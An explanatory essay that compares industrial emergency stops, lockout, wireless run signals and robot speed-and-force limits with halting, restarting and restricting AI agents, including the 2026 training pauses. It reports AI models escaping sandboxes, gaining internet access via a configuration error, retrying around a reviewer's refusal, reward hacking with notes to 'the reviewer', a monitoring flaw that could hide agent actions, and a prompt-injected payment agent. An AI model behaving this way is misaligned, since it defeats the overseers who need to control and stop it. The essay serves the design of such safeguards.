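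NIST's guide advises manufacturers to protect against electrical failures that could cause a sudden start-up, and the same holding contact does this for power cuts. If the depot loses power, the contact opens, and the belt stays still when power returns.

Under the Regulation, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stoppage if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. For example, a conveyor belt that pauses because the next one is full can start again when there is room. An emergency stop command, by contrast, lasts until someone deliberately releases it.

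### Locking off the energy

A latched button does not protect a mechanic who is replacing the conveyor's drum, because anyone can release it and press start. The mechanic first disconnects the belt from its power supply, locks the switch in the off position with a personal padlock and keeps the key. The mechanic then tries to start the belt to check that the right switch is off. If three people work on the belt, each adds a padlock, and nobody can restore the power until all three are off. They may also have to block the belt, since a loaded belt on a slope can roll back even without power.

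Investigators who examine a halted AI agent need similar protection. They may spend days reading its files, and another team could restart the run in that time and overwrite the files. A provider could let each team place its own hold on the run, and could block a restart until every team has lifted its hold.

### Software that restarts by itself

An operator tells Kubernetes, the server-management program, how many copies of a program should be running. Kubernetes keeps comparing that number with the copies it finds and replaces any that stop. If a program keeps crashing, Kubernetes by default waits 10 seconds before restarting it, then 20, then 40, up to five minutes. An operator who kills an agent's process may find a new one running almost at once, because the recovery software treats the deliberate stop as a crash. To make the stop last, the operator has to set the number of copies to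 zero and check that no other tool will raise it again.

The rule for automatic machines would also work for AI systems: software may restart a process after a crash but never after an emergency stop. The provider would need to keep a record of emergency stops, which the recovery software must check before each start and must not be able to change.

OpenAI's shutdown system for research comes close to this. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says that each research job has its own identifier, and that the program running the model must get permission from a central service called Control Room before it produces an answer. If staff have stopped the job, the service rejects the request, so restarting the job's process does not override the stop. A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the servers store earlier permissions for a short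 time. If Control Room fails, requests to the models are refused until it recovers. Its list of stopped jobs has to survive the failure, or those jobs could resume when the service returns.

An agent can also undo a stop by trying again. OpenAI describes a model that kept looking for ways out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was meant to stay in, whereas earlier models had given up and returned to the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a test of this behaviour in which each run begins just after an automatic reviewer has refused an action. The model passes if it ends the task or looks for a safer method, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weak setting to get round the reviewer. Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release, never tried to get round the reviewer.

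For tasks that customers run, the user may decide whether to restart. If OpenAI's monitor pauses an Astra task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the company may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. The user knows what the task was for, but may approve the action out of habit. When a customer's own program calls the model directly, the task ends instead of pausing, and the program may well send the same task again without anyone reviewing it.

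### Resuming or starting afresh

A halted agent leaves behind its goal, a record of its steps and unfinished files. Suppose an invoice agent has opened an email with a hidden instruction to pay a stranger, and staff halt it. If they resume from the saved record, the model reads the instruction again. A fresh start removes the instruction but loses the work, and staff should first copy the record for investigators. A fresh start does not fix a fault in the model's weights, because the new run uses the same weights.

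Resuming can also repeat a step. If the process stopped after the bank received a payment but before the agent recorded it, the resumed agent may pay the invoice twice. Programmers commonly prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, so the bank can reject a duplicate. Staff should also hold back any queued tasks that the halted agent created, and check whether someone has already dealt with the others by hand.

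Sometimes staff can go back to a point before the fault arose. Anthropic did so in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned these habits. It also changed the practice tasks and their scoring, because otherwise the model might have learned the same habits again.

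### Who could certify that the cause is gone

An electrician can replace the robot's gate switch, then open the gate and check that the arm stays still. A fault in a model's learned behaviour is much harder to find and test.

Anthropic's investigation of incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during security tests shows the difficulty. According to its preliminary findings, the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic suspected that training environments that reward cheating had contributed. It trained a model on 80 such environments, and that model broke out of simulated sandboxes and attacked simulated companies. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in those simulations. These results make the suspected cause plausible but do not prove that it produced the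 actual incidents. Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents refers to "unsettled science".

Tests of a repaired model also have limits. OpenAI gave models very hard security exercises and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits such results, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. Even without that problem, these tests have the same statistical limit as tests of the hand detector. A model that passed 300 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of nearly 1%, or about 100 failures among 10,000 agents.

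The developer knows the most about how it trained the model, but it also wants to restart. Its reviewers can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. Outside evaluators such as METR have less reason to hurry, but they depend on the access the developer gives them.

Probably nobody can yet certify that a model has lost a learned tendency. But an outside evaluator could certify that the behaviour did not recur in a stated set of tests, and that the model could not reach anything important if it did. The finding about access deserves more weight in a decision to restart, because people can inspect a network connection much more easily than a model's learned tendencies.

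### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when their own conditions had been met.

| What stopped | Condition for restart | Who judged it | Latest known status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | OpenAI | Resumed in August after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Tested safeguards and more evidence of aligned behaviour | OpenAI | Restarted on 28 August |
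| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, September | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | A new monitor, and for some a manual review or an updated monitor | Anthropic | Most resumed by 31 August, with no later announcement about the rest |

The August pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face. During that incident, OpenAI had already restarted the security tests too early, on 7 July, and it was more careful the second time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff examined each research workload separately before letting it resume, and gave priority to safety research. They kept the largest run on hold while they studied smaller ones. When that run restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

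In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* linked OpenAI's pause in training its newest models to agents' conduct on US government websites. According to the article, OpenAI said it would not resume until it was confident that further safeguards were in place. Outsiders cannot check whether a company is confident, but OpenAI did test its repairs. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments and attempts by its strongest models to break out of them.

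In those attempts, agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The check led the company to fix the flaws before it resumed training. Still, OpenAI designed the test, ran it with its own models and judged the result. A model might also miss an escape route, or find one and not report it.

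Outside evaluators had less influence on the restart. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published weaknesses they had found in an earlier pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

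For the September restart, OpenAI relied mainly on containment, cutting the models off from the internet. Containment does not require proof that the models have stopped looking for a way out. It is a reasonable basis for resuming training, but a weak one for releasing a model that customers will connect to the internet.

Anthropic set more specific conditions for restarting. Most of its high-risk training environments could not resume until a new monitor for them was running. In April it had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review, and an outsider with access could check whether it had passed.

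Anthropic has since delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Delaying a start is easier than stopping something already running. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company will wait longer if safety progress falls short, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research runs continue. Anthropic also agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), but Anthropic still decides whether to start in January.

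### Lifting a shutdown order in California

California's November proposal would give the state a role in restarts. Officials would have to lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed and then investigate, UA.News reports. An order would stay in force during a court challenge, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

Lifting a stop order resembles releasing an emergency stop button, since it permits a restart but leaves the start command to the company. But lifting the order requires less than the sequence at the robot's fence, because officials would not have to know the cause first. This is reasonable because an investigation could take months, and a long shutdown would hurt customers who had nothing to do with the danger.

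A model that is switched off poses no imminent danger, so the proposal, read literally, could require officials to lift an order as soon as it had worked. Legislators could avoid this by making the test whether the danger would return if the model ran again. The proposal also includes licensed, independent organisations that would test models and report to regulators, and they could examine that question before officials lifted the order. If they could not rule out a recurrence, officials could permit a limited restart, for example without internet access, while the investigation continued.

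## Wireless stops and stopping when the link is lost

A crane operator in the parcel depot may carry a radio handset with a red stop button so they can walk beside the load. If the button only sent a "stop" message, the stop would fail whenever the message did not arrive, perhaps because the battery was flat or a steel container blocked the signal. The crane's receiver could not tell whether a message had been lost or the operator had not pressed the button.

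The handset therefore usually sends valid messages many times a second, and the crane may run only while they keep arriving. If they cease, the receiver stops the crane, much as a broken wire stops the conveyor. IEC 62745, the standard for wireless machine controls, calls this a passive stop (IEC, 2017). In an active stop, the handset sends a stop signal. While the operator is not moving anything, the handset can send "neutral" messages, which maintain the link without starting a dangerous movement.

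### How long the crane keeps moving

Suppose the handset sends a message every 50 milliseconds, the receiver stops the crane when the fourth message in a row fails to arrive, and the crane's electrical parts take another 100 milliseconds to respond. The delay is longest if the link fails just after a message has arrived and the operator presses the button at that moment:

longest delay = 4 × 50 + 100 = 300 milliseconds

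When the link is working, the next message carries the stop command, so the delay is at most about 150 milliseconds. A crane moving at 1 metre per second therefore travels at most about 15 centimetres before it starts to brake, compared with 30 centimetres when the link is lost.

A lower limit on missed messages would shorten the delay but cause more false stops. If interference destroys 1% of messages at random, the chance of losing *n* particular messages in a row is 0.01ⁿ. The handset sends 72,000 messages an hour, which gives roughly these results:

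| Missed messages that trigger a stop | Longest delay | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 milliseconds | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 250 milliseconds | 14 hours |
| 4 | 300 milliseconds | 1,400 hours |
| 5 | 350 milliseconds | 16 years |

Sending messages more often is a better way to shorten the delay. With a message every 25 milliseconds and a limit of four, the longest delay is also 200 milliseconds, but false stops occur about every 700 hours instead of every 8 minutes.

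Real interference often comes in bursts, so these figures are optimistic. If a container blocks the signal for half a second, the receiver misses about ten messages and stops the crane under any of the limits in the table. An operator whose crane stops every few minutes has a strong reason to try to bypass the system, as workers in the German surveys did with awkward guards.

### Garbled messages

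If a receiver accepted a garbled message as valid, it might keep the crane running or start a movement. Each message can therefore carry the receiver's address and an error-detecting code. IEC gives designers two options. They can keep the chance of accepting a garbled message below one in 100 million, assuming that interference corrupts one bit in a thousand. Or they can make any two messages differ by at least four bits or a twentieth of the message length, whichever is greater, which is five bits for a 100-bit message.

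At 72,000 messages an hour, a limit of one undetected error in 100 million messages would allow about one every 1,400 hours under that level of interference. IEC's draft second edition, which went out for a vote in November 2025, adds an hourly limit that would keep the rate of undetected errors below 1% of the failure rate specified for the safety function. If that failure rate is 10⁻⁶ an hour, the handset in the example would need a chance of undetected error below about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ per message.

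### What the rules require when the link fails

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a failed or faulty wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and neither may the interruption or return of a network connection. In particular, the machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding. A crane that released its load when it lost its signal would break this rule even if it had stopped moving.

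The Regulation requires a remote-controlled mobile machine to stop automatically and immediately if it receives a stop signal, if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives "within a specified time". The manufacturer sets that time. These rules are especially important because the Regulation's section on stopping, which contains the emergency stop clause, does not apply to a mobile machine's travelling function.

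The machine must also respond only to the intended control units. Otherwise a handset for one crane might move another crane, or keep that crane running after its own operator's signal has failed.

A table on the compliance site Certifico links the wireless control clause of IEC 60204-1 to IEC 62745. According to the IEC draft, IEC 60204-1 does not allow a machine's only emergency stop to be wireless. The depot's crane therefore also needs an emergency stop that works without the handset.

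The draft would make an automatic stop compulsory for wireless controls with safety functions. If the operator is still pushing the "up" lever when the signal returns, the hoist must not move until the receiver has received a neutral message and the operator has acted deliberately, for example by releasing the lever and pushing it again. Operators must also be able to end the handset's transmission readily, such as by removing the battery without a tool, and this must cause a passive stop. The European version is not due until June 2027, and the text may still change.

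A live link does not prove that anyone is paying attention, because a handset can go on sending neutral messages after its operator has fainted. The draft gives hold-to-run controls, which allow movement only while someone keeps pressing them, as one example of protection against accidental commands. Such a control would also stop the crane if the operator let go, but not if he fell on it and kept it pressed.

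### Buttons that look live but are not

A robot programmer may unplug a portable control box and leave it on a bench with its red stop button showing. The robot then runs from another panel. In an emergency, a colleague may grab the box and lose several seconds pressing a button that does nothing.

A passive stop does not solve this problem, because someone disconnected the box on purpose and the robot no longer checks for its signal. A note on portable control boxes in the 1996 edition of ISO 13850 warns designers to avoid confusion between active and inactive controls when people can disconnect an emergency stop device. The 2015 edition has a separate clause on portable controls, including how to reset wireless ones. A designer might fit a button that glows red only while connected, or provide a closed cabinet for unplugged boxes.

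An AI provider's staff could make the same mistake with an on-screen shutdown page. If engineers move the agents to different servers and the page still shows a "stop" button, the button may appear to work while the agents keep running. The page should show when it last received a signal from the agents. If that signal is too old, the page should disable the button and display a clear warning.

### Supervising machines that drive themselves

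Autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck carrying pallets through the depot, has a mode in which it performs its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, the Regulation requires such machinery to have a "supervisory function" that lets a person monitor it remotely and give it a few commands.

The system must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of where the truck is, what it is doing and whether its position is safe. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor may use it only to stop the truck, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, not for routine driving.

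The truck must still protect people by itself. It has to work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. A supervisor's command must not override these protections, so the truck should not carry out a command to move to its parking bay if a worker is in the way.

The truck must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. This resembles the crane's run signal, but the supervisor does not have to watch continuously, provided the function remains active and can raise an alert. The Regulation sets no time limit for stopping the truck if the function fails.

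Under one provision, the system may allow the supervisor's commands only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. This is sensible for starting the truck, but read literally, it also blocks a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor may most want one. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the truck stop automatically whenever the picture is lost.

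### Permission to run an AI agent

An AI agent's permission to use its tools could likewise expire unless a separate service renewed it. Suppose each permission lasts five minutes and the service renews it every minute. If staff stop the renewals, an agent that acts every two seconds can take up to 150 more actions. Staff should therefore also send an immediate stop command and rely on the expiry if the command does not get through.

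Shorter permissions cause more unnecessary stops, as does a lower limit on the crane's missed messages. The five-minute permission lasts through a four-minute failure of the renewal service, but a one-minute permission renewed every 30 seconds might expire during a failure of 31 seconds. OpenAI's Control Room, which works in a similar way, can take 35 seconds to stop a research job, long enough for the same agent to take about 17 actions.

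Some researchers have proposed putting the check into AI chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the American think tank CNAS, discusses chips that need an operating licence which a regulator can renew remotely. In James Petrie's 2024 design for "offline licensing", a chip works only if it has an unused licence from a regulator. Petrie argues that changing the chips' built-in software could add this to some existing chip models. He acknowledges that people with physical access could attack the mechanism, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips might be difficult and expensive.

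A licence that lasts a month would be a poor emergency stop. If chips renew on different days and the regulator refuses all renewals from today, half of them will still be running after 15 days. Such a licence is better suited to smuggled or stolen chips, which nobody can reach with a stop command. Losing the licence would also stop a chip's harmless work, such as weather forecasting, along with any dangerous agent it was running.

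### Who holds the renewal key

Whoever holds the key that renews a model's permission to run can also withhold that permission. A provider loses money when its model is off, so it has a reason to keep renewing. A government has less commercial interest in keeping the model on, but it could use the key to silence a company or pressure another country. A chipmaker could use it to cut off a customer in a commercial dispute.

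Splitting the key among several organisations reduces the risk of abuse, but it also matters how many of them must approve a renewal. Suppose there are five holders, each independently unavailable 1% of the time. If all five must approve, any one of them can stop the system, but absences will block renewal about 4.9% of the time. If three approvals are enough, absences will block renewal only about 0.001% of the time, but it takes three refusals to stop the system. One refusal should probably be enough to stop a single agent, while a three-in-five rule seems more reasonable for a model with millions of users.

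The renewal service also creates a common cause of failure. An expired security certificate there could stop every agent that depends on the service, while a flat handset battery stops only one crane. Providers can run several independent renewal servers and stagger the expiry times, which gives engineers longer before the last agents stop. They could also let some agents fall back to a limited mode, in which a hospital's scheduling agent, for example, might still display appointments but not change them.

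### Attacks on the link

An attacker who jams the crane's radio signal can stop the crane but cannot keep it running if the passive stop works. Replaying messages is more dangerous, because an attacker could record valid "run" messages and resend them after the operator's signal stops, so the receiver never detects a gap. The IEC draft includes scales for rating protection against both jamming and replay. A common defence against replay is to number each message and protect the number with a secret key, so the receiver can reject old messages.

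Permissions for AI systems need the same protection, as well as a clock or counter that the agent cannot change. If an agent could set a server's clock back, its permission might never expire. An agent that stole the renewal key could renew its own permission indefinitely. Blocking the renewal service would be the equivalent of jamming, and someone could use it to shut down a competitor's agents without breaking into them.

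None of this affects copied weights on hardware that does not check for permission, or ordinary programs that an agent has left on other people's servers.

### Whether AI systems should stop by default

The best reason to stop by default is that staff do not have to find every copy. If every server had required a current permission to run OpenAI's research model in July 2026, the version that staff overlooked would have stopped by itself when its permission expired. Expiring permissions also work when an agent has cut staff off from the server it runs on, provided the agent cannot forge a renewal or run without one.

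The argument against it is that stopping is not always safe, and the people who depend on a model have no say in when its permission lapses. A crane can usually hold its load and wait, but a hospital that relies on a model for emergency admissions may have nobody free to do the work by hand when a renewal server crashes at night. Providers would also automate the renewals, since nobody can approve thousands of agents every few minutes. Unless each renewal depended on a recent check of what the agent had done, the service, like the fainted operator's handset, could then keep renewing permission for an agent that no one was watching.

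These objections are stronger against stopping a whole model than against stopping one agent. An agent that can move money or create administrator accounts should lose that access within minutes if the link to its supervisor fails, because a false stop usually just delays one customer. Mandating the same rule for a model used by hospitals would first require evidence that the hospitals could manage without it.

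## Robots that limit speed and force instead of stopping

A crate-stacking robot behind a fence rarely has to stop for people, because workers go in only to clear a jam or make a repair. Suppose instead that a worker beside the robot approaches it twice a minute to label a crate. If the robot stopped for 10 seconds each time, it would stand still for a third of the shift.

Robot standards allow a robot to keep moving near people if it can stop before reaching them or moves too gently to injure them.

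### From fenced cells to shared workspaces

Robot installations traditionally kept people out while the robot was active, according to the introduction to ISO/TS 15066 (reproduced by Certifico). Companies therefore often could not automate jobs that needed a person's help. ISO published the technical specification in 2016 to explain how robots and people could work in the same space.

The main robot safety standard is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 its installation in a workplace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition of Part 2 listed four ways for people and robots to share a workspace but gave few details. A 2016 specification added more. The 2025 edition of Part 2 incorporated most of that specification, though not all of it became binding.

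| Content from ISO/TS 15066 | Place in ISO 10218-2:2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for the distance between robot and person | Annex L | Binding |
| Force and pressure limits for 29 places on the body | Annex M | Guidance |
| Method for measuring force and pressure | Annex N | Guidance |

The main text requires installers to measure the forces and pressures of any contact, and it refers to Annex M. An installer who used different limits would presumably have to justify them. The 2016 specification is still on sale, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* predicts that it will become a separate standard.

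The 2025 editions replace the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because whether a robot is safe for shared work depends on what it is doing. A light arm with rounded edges may be harmless carrying a cardboard box but dangerous carrying a knife. The new term covers the robot, its tool, the object it handles and the task.

### Four ways to share a workspace

- In a monitored standstill, the robot stops when a person comes near. Its motors stay on, and a safety function checks that it does not move. It can carry on as soon as the person leaves.
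- In hand guiding, the person steers the arm directly, for example to lower a heavy crate onto a pallet.
- In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the person, and the robot slows down or stops before the two can touch.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person, but only within limits on force and pressure.

Robots that work in these ways still have emergency stops. ISO/TS 15066 lists ISO 13850 among the standards it depends on, and Hartmann and colleagues count the emergency stop among a robot's basic functions. A monitored standstill could not replace the emergency stop, because the motors stay powered, as in a category 2 stop.

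### How much distance the robot needs

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a minimum distance, which is the sum of several parts:

*S* = person's approach + robot's travel before braking + robot's travel while braking + allowances for intrusion and measurement error

In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) calculated the protective separation distance for a robot arm that moved at 1 metre per second, reacted in 0.1 seconds and braked in 0.43 seconds. They assumed that the person walked at 1.6 metres per second, the specification's default.

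| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.53 | 0.85 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.5 × 0.43 | 0.22 m |
| Intrusion before the sensor detects the person | None in this set-up | 0 m |
| Error in the robot's measured position | From the robot's data | 0.0001 m |

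The total distance is 1.17 metres, to which Svarny and colleagues added margins for the size of the person's body and the robot's parts. Nearly three-quarters of the 1.17 metres comes from the person walking towards the robot. Halving the braking time would shorten the distance by about 45 centimetres, mostly because the person would have less time to walk. Their calculation uses the robot's average speed during braking. The specification's more cautious method uses the robot's full speed, which would raise the total to about 1.38 metres.

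The calculated distance is reliable only if the inputs are accurate. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example in which an arm moving at 5 metres per second needs a distance of only 24 centimetres, before allowances for intrusion and the person's position. The example assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and within 5 centimetres, but an arm braking evenly from that speed over that time would travel 25 centimetres.

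A designer can also reverse the calculation and ask how fast the robot may move at a given distance. In the version in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022), the highest permitted speed is

*v* = √(*h*² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *aT* − *h*

where *h* is the person's speed, *a* is the robot's braking rate, *T* is its reaction time, *S* is the current distance and *C* is the allowance for sensor error. With a braking rate of 2.5 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and no sensor error, a robot could move at 0.9 metres per second when the person is 1 metre away and at 0.4 when they are half a metre away. It would have to stop at 16 centimetres.

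Slowing a robot instead of stopping it can save a lot of working time. Svarny and colleagues had a robot arm move objects while an operator repeatedly reached in to replace one. They compared set-ups that stopped the arm whenever the operator came close with others that first slowed it to 0.42 metres per second. The fastest safe set-up slowed the arm when any part of the operator's upper body came near and stopped it only for the head. However, the camera that tracked the operator was not certified for safety use, so a factory could not simply copy the design.

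### How fast a robot may touch someone

Power and force limiting sets a robot's speed limit based on the force that a part of the body can tolerate. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the formula for this limit by modelling the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the soft tissue, and its stiffness *k* is the force needed to compress it by one unit of distance.

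When the robot hits, the tissue compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force is greatest. The energy that has gone into the tissue is ½*μv*², where *v* is the speed at impact and *μ* combines the two masses:

*μ* = *m*₁*m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

A spring under force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

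The robot's effective mass is the portion of its mass involved in the collision. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as the mass of the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 24 kilograms of moving parts and a 3-kilogram load has an effective mass of 15 kilograms. The table gives the formula's results for that arm in a brief impact over 1 square centimetre.

| | Chest | Hand |
|---|---|---|
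| Effective mass of the body part | 40 kg | 0.6 kg |
| Stiffness | 25 N/mm | 75 N/mm |
| Permitted force | 240 N | 280 N |
| Combined mass *μ* | 10.9 kg | 0.58 kg |
| Highest speed | 0.46 m/s | 1.35 m/s |

The robot may hit a hand almost three times as fast as a chest, mainly because a free hand is light and the impact pushes it away. The chest values match those that Svarny and colleagues took from the specification. For the hand, however, Zanella and colleagues' speed limits imply a permitted force of about 400 newtons, which would allow 1.9 metres per second. These higher figures probably come from the pressure limit alone. Since the robot must respect both the force and pressure limits, the lower speed is safer to use.

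A hand trapped between the robot and a table cannot move away, and the permitted force halves because the pressure lasts longer. Treating the hand as immovable gives a speed limit of 140/√(15 × 75,000), or 0.13 metres per second, a tenth of the limit for a free hand. Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO/TS 15066 for lowering the permitted force in this case but still calculating the speed as if the hand could move. For the 15-kilogram example, that method would allow 0.67 metres per second, five times the limit under their model. This is a serious weakness because clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*.

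A robot that cannot detect which part of the body it might hit has to move slowly enough for the worst case. Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.10 metres per second for a lighter arm, with an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms, if it might trap someone's face. With good tracking and no risk of trapping, the same arm could often move more than ten times as fast.

### The evidence on pain

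The limits are meant to keep contact below the point at which it starts to hurt. Zanella and colleagues trace them partly to a University of Mainz study, which used slow, steady pressure to measure that point at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification doubles the limits everywhere except the head and face.

Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) give a less reassuring account in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, reporting that the limits came from a literature survey and that no experiments with people had verified them. The two accounts may be compatible if the pressure limits came from Mainz and the force limits from older literature. Behrens and Zimmermann make the same criticism of the stiffness values, which determine how measuring instruments imitate the body. Correcting only the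 force limits could therefore produce misleading tests.

In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) tested impacts and pinching on 112 people to produce new limits. Another experiment, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, found that pain began below the specification's limits, but the most that people could bear was above them. Very few of those who reached their maximum had even minor bruising. A robot that keeps to the limits may therefore cause pain, but these results suggest it is unlikely to cause serious injury if the contact resembles the tests.

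There is still little data on impacts. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* notes that most earlier results concern pinching or clamping, and the study itself tested only two places on the body. In 2016 the specification came with a warning that its force values were likely to change, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 kept them unchanged, according to Zanella and colleagues.

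Even so, an engineer can use the limits to calculate how fast the robot may move, and an inspector can measure whether it exceeds the permitted force. The same method would still work with new limits based on better pain data.

### Restricting an AI agent without halting it

An AI provider can also restrict an agent and let it keep working, which costs the customer less than ending the run.

| Restriction | Example | What can still go wrong |
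|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | One payment a minute | A single payment may be very large |
| Narrower tool access | The agent loses its email tool | It can misuse the tools it keeps |
| Reduced permissions | It can read files but not change them | It can still leak what it reads |
| Throttling | The model produces output at a tenth of its usual speed | The agent can do the same things more slowly |

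A rate limit works best together with a limit on the size of each action. Take the earlier agent that acts every two seconds and that staff need 15 minutes to stop, and suppose that each action is a payment. If no payment can exceed €500, the greatest possible loss is

30 payments a minute × €500 × 15 minutes = €225,000

A limit of one payment a minute reduces the damage done before the stop takes effect to €7,500. This resembles the robot's protective distance, because the provider chooses a speed at which that damage is still tolerable. The limit must apply to the customer's whole account, or the agent could start 30 copies of itself and make one payment a minute from each.

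The calculation is possible because the controlled quantity, money, also measures the harm. A limit on how many customer records an agent can delete would work similarly, but most restrictions on agents don't control a quantity that measures harm. In the contact model, halving a robot's speed halves the greatest force on the person it hits, but an agent working at half speed may do just as much harm. An email containing a stolen customer database, for example, does the same damage whenever it arrives. Slower activity may also take longer to notice, which would cancel some of the benefit.

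No published equivalent of the pain tables shows how much harm to expect from an AI agent at 10 actions a minute compared with 100, or with three tools compared with ten. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, which would have Homeland Security consider throttling, an official could order a provider to halve a model's speed without any evidence that this would make an attack less damaging.

Developers could start collecting this evidence by running the same agents in simulated companies under different limits and recording the damage. They would have to repeat the tests for each new model and set of tools, since a more capable model may do more harm with each action. The robot standards set a useful precedent by judging the whole application, because a model that is harmless with access to a calendar may be dangerous with a password to the payroll system.

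Good measurements could also justify lighter rules for weak systems. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 generally requires performance level d for safety functions. Level b is enough for robots with a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. A stop mandate could similarly set lighter requirements for an agent that cannot move more than €100 or change any records, because those limits cap the harm directly. An agent should not qualify for the lighter requirements merely because it runs slowly.

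## Dividing stop duties between makers and users

EU law requires the manufacturer to build the emergency stop and the employer whose staff use the machine to keep the stop working. It divides these duties because a stop that worked on delivery can fail five years later if nobody tests it.

### Product law and workplace law

The Machinery Regulation is product law, so its main duties apply before a machine goes on sale or into use. The European Union's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009), known as the Work Equipment Directive, covers the machine's working life. It consolidates a law from 1989. An employer must:

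- choose equipment that suits the work and the hazards of the workplace
- maintain it so that it meets the legal requirements for as long as it is in use
- have competent people inspect it where faulty installation or wear could make it dangerous, and record the results
- train the workers who use it.

The Directive requires an emergency stop only "where appropriate", depending on the hazards and the machine's normal stopping time. This requirement matters most for equipment that product law does not fully cover, such as old machines. Employers had four years to bring machines already in use at the end of 1992 up to the Directive's minimum requirements. Product law could not have required these upgrades, because it applies when a machine is new. An AI stop mandate could likewise give companies a few years to add stops to agents they already use.

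Each member state puts the Directive into national law and may add stricter rules. Britain's version, the *Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* (PUWER), still applies even though the UK has left the EU. It requires employers, where appropriate, to provide "one or more readily accessible emergency stop controls". As in product law, this duty does not apply where the ordinary stop is quick enough.

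PUWER also covers more people than the Directive requires. If a business has some control over the equipment, how it is used or the people who use it, the business has the same duties as an employer, "to the extent of his control". A contractor who supervises a factory's press operators, for example, must make sure they know how to use the stop, even though the factory owns the press. A company that sells a machine has no PUWER duties for it, because product law covers the sale.

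### One press from design to modification

The manufacturer of a mechanical press designs its emergency stop and describes the design in a technical file. If a mistake in the circuit lets the press keep stamping after someone hits the button, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall the presses and tell the authorities about the danger. A factory that builds a press for its own use has the same duties as a manufacturer.

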